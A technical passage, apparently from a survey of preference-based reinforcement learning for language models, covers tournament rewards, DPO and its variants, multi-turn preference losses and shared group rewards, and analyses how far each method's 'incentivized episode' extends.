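| ArenaRL | Research reports | 25.2 | 64.3 |
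| Tournament-GRPO | Research reports | 50.7 | 55.1 |

These gains don't all come from comparing responses. Pref-GRPO used a different reward model from the baselines, so its 5.8-point gain combines the effects of the reward model and the form of the reward. In ArenaRL, the judge read each agent's reasoning and tool use, but the baselines' judge scored only the final answers. The gap in the research task also partly reflects whether the agents finished. The ArenaRL agent delivered a valid answer in 99% of cases, but the agents trained on absolute scores did so in only 17% to 21%, often because they ran out of space for text.

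The Tournament-GRPO experiment is a cleaner test because all the methods used the same judge, data and number of attempts. Its best score comes from one of ten tournament designs, each trained once. At the same stage of training, the designs scored between 46.0 and 55.1, with an average of 51.8. That average is about a point above the best method with absolute scores, but the other four methods with absolute scores reached 32.1 to 41.2. Comparing every pair reached 50.6. Comparisons therefore did well more consistently than absolute scores, but the evidence for a particular tournament format is weak. Comparisons also took longer to train, with the first checkpoint taking about 11 hours with absolute scores, 68 hours with three tournaments per group and 89 hours with all pairs.

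Tournament rewards are also hard to interpret because they measure only how the members of a group did against one another. A rising or flat training reward doesn't show whether the model is improving, so Yang and colleagues use a separate test set to check.

Judges often favor a response because they read it first or last. ArenaRL runs each comparison in both orders and adds up the results. Beam's developers used the same order for every reply to a given prompt, so the bias raises or lowers the whole group's rewards and subtracting the group mean removes it.

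When a program checks answers, a group of responses that all get the same reward causes no update, but comparing the responses can provide a reward signal. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) holds a tournament only in such groups and uses the checker's verdicts in all others. A judge compares the written reasoning of each new response with the best, worst and median so far, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores. These scores also have an unknown constant, so a penalty on large scores centers them on zero. Across math and programming tests, the method beat training with the checker alone by 7.6% on average and sped up training by 27% to 41%. However, in a group where every answer is wrong, the most convincing wrong answer gets a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by setting a minimum acceptable score.

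### Comparisons over long tasks

The methods so far compare finished outputs. MTPO, the method for whole conversations, compares complete transcripts and gives each response credit for the final result. Two papers from 2026 cover what happens when a task is much longer or has no natural end.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, define a Markov decision contest. It has the states and actions of a Markov decision process, but in place of a reward it has a preference margin $M$, which measures how much a person prefers one combination of state and action to another. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if it wins or ties against every other policy $\pi'$:

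$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim x^{\pi},\;z'\sim x^{\pi'}}\big[M(z,z')\big] \ge 0$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are state-action pairs, and $x^{\pi}$ is the long-run share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each pair. Suppose pair A has a margin of 0.2 over pair B. A policy that spends 60% of its time in A and 40% in B then has an advantage over one that splits its time equally: $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.02$.

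If the margin between two situations is the difference between their rewards, the contest reduces to an ordinary decision process. Margins can also be cyclic. For example, a person who compares robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer the first robot to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

The contest never resets, so it has no episodes in the usual sense. The objective counts all of an action's effects on how much time the agent later spends in each state, however far ahead. In an actual training run, the incentivized episode would depend on how long after an action its results still affect the updates, and it could not outlast the run.

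Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current state, not its history, if every fixed rule for choosing actions eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Under the same condition, a computer can find an exact solution in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, as it can for ordinary rewards, even though the contest is a more general problem. For larger problems, they offer an iterative method whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, and they tested a neural-network version on 13 contests.

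Yu keeps ordinary episodes but compares them at intermediate steps. Several attempts start from the same state. At a given step, a judge compares each pair of attempts that are still running on what happened from that step onward. An action's advantage is the average of its results, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Yu proves that the average update is the ordinary policy gradient with one change. In place of the total reward from step $t$ onward, $G_t$, it uses:

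$$c_t\,u_t(G_t), \qquad c_t = 1-(1-p_t)^{K-1}$$

The function $u_t$ is the chance of beating a random attempt that is still running minus the chance of losing to it. The factor $c_t$ is the probability that at least one of the other $K-1$ attempts is still running, when each has a probability $p_t$ of reaching step $t$. With four attempts and a 20% chance of reaching a late step, $c_t$ is 0.49, so actions at that step get about half the usual weight. An early action still gets credit for late events because the judge compares everything that follows it, so the weighting doesn't shorten the episode.

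A good action can lose its comparison because earlier mistakes left its attempt in a worse state than the other attempt at the same step. To correct for this, Yu trains a second network on past comparisons to predict the result from the two states alone, then subtracts that prediction from the actual result. The prediction doesn't depend on the action, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update.

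Comparisons don't record the size of a win or loss. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 with a probability of 90% and −20 otherwise. The risky action averages −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons, so training favors it. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, also favored the risky action in all 20 of Yu's runs, as we would expect from the earlier example in which a plain answer beat a better joke. Extending the episode doesn't fix this, because a disaster late in a task can fall inside the incentivized episode and still count as only one lost comparison.

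A judge's errors matter mainly when they affect clear cases. Reversing 25% of verdicts at random halves the average signal, and it made learning collapse in Yu's experiments. The same error rate did almost no harm when the errors were concentrated among near-ties.

Yu tested the method in six environments and found no detectable loss from replacing numerical rewards with comparisons at the same level of detail. Only 10% of the comparisons were enough if they covered all pairs at a few moments. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method still fell short of PPO with numerical rewards. In a small test with a language model as the judge, the agent had to land while also meeting a requirement that the usual reward left out. It learned the requirement in all five runs but landed far less often than agents trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training, nearly every attempt failed,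 and the judge could hardly distinguish between the failures.

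## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a winning response and a losing one, to make the raters' choices more probable. Unlike most of the methods described so far, it doesn't sample responses from the policy during training or give each one a reward, so it isn't obvious what an episode would be. DPO comes from the same bandit problem as ordinary RLHF, so its derivation is a good place to start.

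### From the bandit problem to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual objective for single responses, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. If the policy can be any probability distribution, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

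DPO avoids computing the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ by the same kind of subtraction as REFUEL. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels. What remains is the probability of a rater's choice, written entirely in terms of policies. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and minimizes:

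$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the score. I call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward and the logarithm inside it the log-ratio.

In the currency example, the rater scored the first response 7 if it was a direct answer and 4 if it was a question. The best policy for $\beta = 3$ asked 27% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy. Its implicit rewards are 1.14 for answering directly and −1.86 for asking, both lower than the rater's scores by $\beta\log Z = 5.86$. The difference between them is still 3 points, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the direct answer 95% of the time. If they did,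 DPO would reach the same 27%.

The two methods share an optimum only if raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$. The comparisons must also cover all the responses that matter, with enough labels to show how often each one wins, and RLHF must recover the right reward and optimize it fully. Rafailov and colleagues call the assumptions behind their representation theorem mild.

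*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case with a less flexible policy in which DPO stays at the reference policy, while RLHF with the correct reward finds a better one. Choosing new pairs online with a specialized sampling method doesn't help DPO. In another case, RLHF does worse because its more flexible reward model overfits. With a restricted policy, the two methods compromise differently, as DPO fits the choices in its dataset as well as it can and RLHF maximizes the average score of what the policy writes.

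In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, so these results don't show which method works better for today's larger models.

### One weight for two responses

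Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the resulting update is:

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. A single weight in front multiplies both pushes, and it depends on both responses. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy already gives the winner a log-ratio of +2, meaning that it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as under the reference policy:

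| Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Implicit rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.500β |
| +2 | −3 | 0.2 and −0.3 | 0.378β |
| +2 | +4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.550β |

The top row is the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and every pair has the same weight. In the middle row, the policy already ranks the pair correctly, so the weight is smaller. In the bottom row, it ranks the pair wrongly, and the push on the winner is 46% stronger than in the middle row, although the winner's text and log-ratio are the same in both. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the model degenerate.

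A group baseline also makes one response's update depend on another response, but that dependence cancels on average. The proof required the responses to come from the policy and the baseline to be independent of the response it multiplied. DPO meets neither condition, because its pairs come from a fixed dataset and its weight depends on both responses whose gradients it multiplies. The dependence therefore remains, but it changes only the size of each response's update. However likely the loser becomes, the winner's term still pushes the winner's probability up.

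### What could count as an episode

One view is that DPO has no episode. In the original method, the reference model generated the preference pairs before training began. The policy generates nothing during training, so it never moves from a starting state to a terminal one, and the procedure is mathematically supervised classification. Training on a fixed dataset also has a real safety benefit, because the policy can't change its later training data by what it writes, whereas the agent in Carlsmith's thought experiment can make the next day richer.

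A preference pair isn't a sequence of actions, so it doesn't fit as an episode, even though the rater compared the two responses and the loss has a single term for both. The reference model wrote them independently, so neither affected the other. Treating the pair as an episode would imply that one response could earn credit by changing the other.

I think the episode in DPO is best understood as a single response. DPO solves a one-action bandit problem, and its ideal policy maximizes the reward of each response separately, minus a KL penalty. As in ordinary RLHF, the whole response shares one label. Carlsmith's causal test gives the same result if we apply it to the actions in the dataset, because a rater's judgment of a response shapes that response's gradient and events after the judgment have no effect on it.

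The DPO formula doesn't fix the length of the episode, and neither does the single-response update that uses Q-values. If raters chose between two investment plans after following each for a year, the same DPO code would train the model on preferences that reflect a year of consequences.

### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can improve even when the preferred response becomes less likely. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 3, the gap between them grows by 2 and the loss decreases.

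Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Several earlier papers had reported it and attributed it to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or the instruction fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues reproduced it with a single prompt and single-token answers. When they used DPO to train models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell during training from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 in OLMo-1B and from 0.65 to as low as 0.44 in Gemma-2B. Some of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes".

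Shared parameters explain how this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the winner's log-probability changes in proportion to:

$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

Suppose the model has only two parameters, with $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$. The step is in the direction $(-1,-1)$, which changes the winner's log-probability by −1 and the loser's by −3, so lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. If every response had its own separately adjustable score, the winner's probability would always rise.

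Razin and colleagues derive a similar expression from the model's internal representations of the two responses and use it to score how similar they are. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs largely prevented this and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses.

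A fixed dataset makes this kind of error hard to correct. If "Yes" gains probability but appears in no pair, no update pushes it down. In RLHF, the policy would start to produce "Yes", and the reward model could give it a low score. The increase in probability doesn't extend the episode, because it is a side effect of the update and doesn't result from anything that followed a response.

### Unpaired labels and bounded gaps

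Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) shows that learning of this kind doesn't need pairs. Raters mark each response as desirable or undesirable. With $u$ for a response's log-ratio, the loss for one response, as *SLIME* (2026) gives it, is:

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(u-z_0))\big] & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(u-z_0)) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The settings $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for having many more labels of one kind. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's average divergence from the reference policy, which the trainer estimates on other prompts. As with DPO, other samples therefore change the size of the push on each response but not its direction. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $u = 2$, for example, a desirable response gets a push of $0.248\beta\lambda_D$ when $z_0 = 0$ and $0.122\beta\lambda_D$ when $z_0 = 20$.

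*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a version that set $z_0$ to zero, which removes even this link between samples. On each dataset one version was clearly better, but neither was better overall. KTO took up to 60% longer to train. *KTO* (2024) also tested the method after discarding 90% of the desirable examples, which left most undesirable ones without a counterpart. The method still matched or beat DPO on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against treating the pair as the basic unit of this training.

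Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the pairs but changes what counts as a large enough gap. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, DPO can be under-regularized because it removes the separately learned reward function, and the policy may end up always giving the same answer. IPO instead pulls the gap between the log-ratios toward a fixed target:

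$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

We can calculate the best gap for a prompt with two responses, assuming $\beta = 0.1$:

| Share of raters who prefer the first response | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
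| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

A dataset usually has one label for each pair, which looks like the bottom row, so DPO can always reduce the loss by widening the gap.

IPO's ideal policy maximizes the probability of beating a response drawn from $\mu$, the fixed policy that supplied the data, minus the usual penalty. A response's reward is therefore its average win rate against $\mu$, so the choice of $\mu$ can change which response IPO favors. Suppose answer A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If 80% of the dataset's responses are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, B's average win rate is 85.5% and A's is 58.5%, so IPO favors B. If 80% are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, A is slightly ahead, with 51.5% against B's 50.5%.

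*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO ranks the best response first. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, sampling can't change IPO's ranking, but it still affects the gaps between responses. So each response in the dataset can affect how the others are trained. But the dataset is complete before training starts, so no response can be rewarded for changing which alternatives it is compared with.

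### New pairs from the current policy

Trainers often repeat the process in rounds. The current policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model labels them, and DPO trains the next policy on the resulting pairs. One advantage is that the pairs contain responses the model tends to generate.

Gao et al. included several versions of DPO in their REFUEL experiments with a simulated user. When DPO trained only on the final responses of logged conversations, the model won 45.8% of comparisons with its own starting version, averaged over five turns, so training had made it worse. The win rate was 51.6% when the current policy generated new final responses, and 53.7% when it also generated the histories. All three versions trained only the last turn, so the differences come from sampling from the current policy.

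Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses rounds to approach the policy that Nash learning looks for, which no other policy beats. In round $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates each one's win rate against $\pi_t$. The trainers then fit the next policy to these win rates, using the loss that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, write as:

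$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\frac12\Big)\right)^2$$

Each response has its own target. With $\beta = 0.1$, a win rate of 60% gives a target of +1, meaning the response should become $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely. One half is a convenient approximation of the exact normalizing constant, but it can be a poor one. In the earlier example, the model wrote two types of answer equally often, and type A beat type B 70% of the time, which gave win rates of 60% and 40%. The targets would then require probabilities of 136% and 18%, which no policy can reach, so the fitted policy can only approximate them. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced SPPO, acknowledges that the constant helps only when it is close to the exact value, and that the theory needs a flexible model and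 data that cover the possible responses well.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues identify another weakness of SPPO. It trains the policy to match a preference model's win probabilities, which can be near 0 or 1 even for two responses that mean almost the same thing. Their S-SPPO moves each win probability toward one half, and moves it further the more similar the responses are. A similarity of 0.9 would shrink a win probability of 95% to 54.5%. S-SPPO also adds a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the responses apart. With Llama-3-8B, it reached a win rate of 52.2% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and avoided the decline over successive rounds that the researchers saw with SPPO.

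*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that IPO is equivalent to a Nash learning algorithm when its pairs come from the current policy.

When DPO is run in repeated rounds, the strongest argument that it has no episode no longer holds, because the policy now acts and its responses shape its later training data. But as in the self-play methods of the previous section, a response gets no credit for its effect on later rounds, so the episode stays the same length. Some trainers also keep old pairs in the dataset. The weight on these pairs changes with the policy, but their labels still reflect only what the rater saw in the first round.

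The loop can still change a policy greatly. Chen, He and colleagues study rounds of IPO in which the trainers choose how many comparison responses come from the current policy and how closely the reference policy follows it. For the same two types of answer and $\beta = 0.1$, if the reference policy never changes, the share of type A rises from 50% to 88% in the first round and stays there. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the advantage accumulates, and the share rises to 88%, 98.2% and then 99.75%. Training then eventually eliminates type B, although 30% of comparisons favor it.

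When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose there are three answers, each of which beats the next with probability $\frac12 + a$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of comparison responses that come from the current policy, and $\alpha$ the extent to which the reference policy follows it, from 0 to 1. Chen, He and colleagues show that the policy keeps oscillating around an even mix if:

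$$\alpha^2+\frac13\left(\frac{a\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2>1$$

With $a = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference policy and all responses from the current policy, the left side is 1.33, so the policy oscillates. If half the responses instead come from a fixed source, the left side is 0.33, and the policy settles on the even mix.

The researchers also simulated these dynamics on preferences derived from human ratings, using 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 that had a consistent ranking. Larger updates and a faster-moving reference produced more oscillation in the cyclic cases and less variety in the consistent ones. Each simulated policy only chose among four fixed responses, so the size of the effect in a language model is uncertain.

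### Preferences over whole conversations

Gao and colleagues point out that DPO, IPO and SPPO all treat a conversation as one long prompt and train only the final response. To train all the model's turns, some earlier work treated the whole transcript as a single response, including messages that the model didn't write. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive a version that leaves those messages out. With $s_h$ for the text before the model's response $y_h$, their multi-turn DPO replaces the implicit reward of a response with a sum over the conversation:

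$$\hat r_\theta(\tau)=\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}$$

The user's messages have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The rest of the DPO loss is unchanged. Putting the same sum into the KTO loss gives multi-turn KTO, which only needs each conversation to be labeled desirable or undesirable.

One label on the whole conversation now affects the gradient of every response the model wrote in it. By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode runs from each response to the end of the conversation, as it does when ordinary RLHF rewards complete conversations.

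Xiong and colleagues used these losses to train models that solve math problems by writing and running code. The preferences came from a simple check of the final answer, and each round used new attempts. Gemma-1.1-7B improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark. The baseline was the same model after instruction fine-tuning only, so the gain combines the effects of preference training and additional practice.

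Code is a convenient case because the same program gives the same output every time. A user's reply is random, and this breaks the derivation. If we treat a conversation $\tau$ as one response with total reward $u(\tau)$, the ideal distribution would be:

$$p^*(\tau)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{u(\tau)/\beta}$$

In the currency example, a direct answer led to a conversation worth 9 points if the user meant US dollars and 3 if the user meant Canadian dollars. Asking led to 8 points either way. Under the formula with $\beta = 3$, 88% of the users who got a direct answer would mean US dollars. In fact, only half do, and the model can't change what they mean. No policy can produce the ideal distribution, because that would require changing the user's replies as well as the model's.

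Multi-turn DPO then attributes to the model's words a difference that comes partly from what the user happened to mean. It should compare the averages, 8 and 6, which would give a gap in implicit reward of 2 and a model that asks 66% of the time. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers the conversation with the question 27% of the time when the user in the other conversation meant US dollars, and 99% of the time when that user meant Canadian dollars. On average, asking wins 63% of comparisons. Multi-turn DPO fits this win rate with a gap of only 0.54, so the model asks 54.5% of the time, however much data it is trained on.

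The error can even reverse the preference. Suppose 80% of users mean US dollars, and a direct answer scores 10 points with them and −10 with the others. The direct answer still averages 6 points, compared with 8 for asking, but it now wins 70% of comparisons. Multi-turn DPO would lower the probability of asking to 43%.

Xiong and colleagues express the error as a sum over the user's replies. With $V$ for the value of the conversation at each point under the best policy, including the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the missing term is:

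$$C=\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,y_h\big]\Big)$$

Each part measures how much better the conversation became than expected after the user replied. For the direct answer, $C$ is +3 if the user meant US dollars and −3 if not. When the next message is fully determined by the previous ones, $C$ is zero. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) extends its theory of DPO beyond one step only for such deterministic environments. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and adding the difference in $C$ to the loss as a margin, which would recover the correct gap of 2 in the currency example. They leave the method for future work and note that it makes DPO harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. REFUEL instead avoids the problem by fitting the average difference between final rewards, so good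 and bad luck cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from another part of the derivation. The constant $Z$ in the solution depends on the text so far. Two responses to the same prompt share it, but two conversations pass through different states after the first response, so their constants don't cancel. Their method, DMPO, penalizes changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action, instead of changes in the policy. This gives one constant for all states. They also normalize for the length of each attempt, since otherwise a longer one would count the constant more often. The result is multi-turn DPO with a weight on each turn. For turn $t$, counted from 0, in an attempt of $T$ turns, it is:

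$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten turns, the first response has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no loss of this kind can exactly optimize the objective in every changing environment. They add that the ideal frequencies may be unreachable because the environment restricts which states can follow one another, but they describe DMPO as a good approximation.

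DMPO was tested on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks with two models of 7 billion parameters. When the losing attempts were full of repeated or meaningless actions, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. With Llama-2, replacing DPO with DMPO raised the average reward in the shopping task from 0.641 to 0.666 but lowered it on familiar household tasks from 0.474 to 0.433. DMPO's advantage was clearest with long losing attempts, where DPO's performance dropped quickly and DMPO's did not.

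*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a computer terminal, pairing a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one from the same environment. As the discount $\gamma$ in this loss approaches zero, only the first response keeps any weight, but the label still depends on the outcome of the entire attempt. The first response can then get credit for a success fifty steps later, while the responses in between get no training. Lowering $\gamma$ therefore leaves the episode at its full length, whereas a discount on rewards would shorten it.

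## Rewards shared between samples

In the methods described so far, other samples can change the size of a response's update, supply its baseline or serve as its opponent, but the gradient is multiplied by the reward for that response or its conversation. Some trainers instead score several samples together and give each one the joint reward. A sample can then be rewarded for helping the others, so an episode can include more than one sample.

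### One result for several samples

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt. With separate rewards and a leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, the group's update is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R_i-b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

With a shared reward $S$, it is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}S(y_1,\ldots,y_G)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Both updates mix the results of different responses. But the baseline $b_i$ doesn't depend on $y_i$, so it cancels on average and each response gets credit only for its own reward. The shared reward $S$ depends on $y_i$, and the average update is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[S]$, the group's expected result. A response that improves the group's result becomes more likely even if it would have scored badly alone.

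Sharing doesn't change the average update if $S$ is the sum of separate rewards and the samples can't influence each other. The update then contains the product $R_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for every pair of responses $i$ and $j$. As with group baselines, this product averages to zero when $i \neq j$, so sharing only adds noise.

If one sample can influence another, $R_j$ depends partly on sample $i$, so the product credits sample $i$ for raising $R_j or penalizes it for lowering $R_j$. In Carlsmith's example of agents on successive days, giving both days their combined reward would favor cooperation by 9 points, while rewarding each day separately favors defection by 1 point.

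Sharing a reward can also matter between samples that can't influence each other, if the shared reward isn't a sum of separate rewards for each sample. Suppose there are two approaches to a type of problem, and exactly one works on each problem. Approach A works on 60% of the problems, but the model can't tell which ones. Separate rewards train the model to always use A. Now suppose two responses share a reward of 1 if either succeeds. If both use A, their average reward is 0.6. If the model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%, the average is 0.76, the most that any mixture can achieve. The shared reward therefore trains the model to keep using B on some samples, even though B is less likely to succeed than A.

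In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a shared reward. One wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a longer one, and neither saw the other's text. The reward depended partly on the ratio of the two lengths and the overlap in vocabulary, and the same advantage multiplied the gradients of both models. Training raised the normalized reward to 94.5%, compared with 23.2% for untrained models working in parallel. All the comparisons used untrained models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing the reward.

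Under Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode here includes the scoring of the group, because each response affects the joint score, which affects the gradient from that response. Sharing the reward does not make the episode longer, because no response can change what the others write. When agents can influence one another, the episode also includes what the others do as a result.

### Rewarding a varied group

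Some rewards called "group" rewards still credit each response separately. One use for them is to encourage variety across responses. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o 100 times to select one of eight countries, and it chose Japan 75% of the time. Each answer was acceptable on its own, so a reward model that scored them one by one would not penalize the repetition.

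Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), keeps GRPO's procedure but calculates the rewards from the whole group. For a list of $L$ items, let $f(y_i)$ be the share of the group's valid answers that are the same as $y_i$. The reward is:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1-\big(f(y_i)-\tfrac1L\big) & \text{if the answer is on the list}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the list is Paris, Rome and London, and a group of four answers contains Paris three times and Rome once. Each "Paris" gets a reward of 0.58 and "Rome" gets 1.08. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.125 for each "Paris" and +0.375 for "Rome", so training makes Rome more likely.

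A repeated answer also lowers the rewards of the other copies, but its own reward doesn't include this harm. When all answers are valid, crediting each response with its own reward pushes the model to make matching answers less likely. Crediting each response with the group's total would push in the same direction exactly twice as hard, whereas with win rates it left nothing to learn. Subtracting the group mean from each response's own reward multiplies the push by $(G-2)/G$, because a repeated answer lowers the other copies' rewards and therefore the baseline. In a group of two, the push disappears because both answers always earn the same reward.

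Anschel and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models only on picking items from random lists, then tested them on new lists. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the models' picks were from an even spread, with 0 meaning that all items were equally common. The average divergence fell from 0.31 to 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.43 to 0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The effect carried over to questions without a list, such as naming a city. In 500 attempts per category, the larger model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. Its stories, poems and jokes also became more varied.

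Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, apply the idea to math problems, where training often narrows a model to a few ways of reasoning. Their Group Cooperative Policy Optimization (GCPO) first gives a value to every set $C$ of responses:

$$v(C)=\log\det\big(I+\eta L_C\big),\qquad L_{ij}=r_i\,r_j\,\langle \bar z_i,\bar z_j\rangle$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The vector $\bar z_i$ represents the response's meaning, and $\langle \bar z_i,\bar z_j\rangle$ measures how similar two responses are. $L_C$ contains these entries for the responses in $C$, and $\eta$ is a hyperparameter. Wrong responses add nothing. With $\eta=1$, the formula gives $\log 2$ for one correct response, $\log 3$ for two identical correct responses and $\log 4$ for two unrelated correct responses.

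GCPO divides the group's value with Shapley values, which Feng, Jiang and colleagues used to divide a dialogue's score among its messages. It then redistributes the original rewards in proportion to these shares. Suppose three of four responses are correct, and two of them use the same method:

| Response | Shapley value | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common method | 0.55 | 1 | 0.92 |
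| Correct, common method | 0.55 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Correct, different method | 0.69 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new rewards always add up to the number of correct responses, so the response using the different method gains exactly what the other two lose. Responses therefore compete for shares of a fixed total, although Chen and colleagues describe the change as a move from competition to cooperation. This competition creates the pressure toward variety. If GCPO credited every response with the group's total, the average update would be the ordinary one for accuracy, without that pressure.

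Qwen3-4B trained with Shapley-value rewards averaged 46.9% accuracy on five math benchmarks, compared with 39.3% with GRPO and 44.4% with the best rival method that encourages diversity. In a separate test, replacing the Shapley values with the drop in the group's value when a response is removed lowered accuracy only slightly, from 49.0% to 48.2%. Letting wrong responses count toward diversity lowered it to 43.6%.

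In both GAPO and GCPO, a response's reward depends on the other responses, much as it depends on an opponent's text in self-play. The response doesn't affect the content of the others, and its update uses its own reward or its share of the total. By the causal test, the episode is therefore still one response.

### Teams that share a reward

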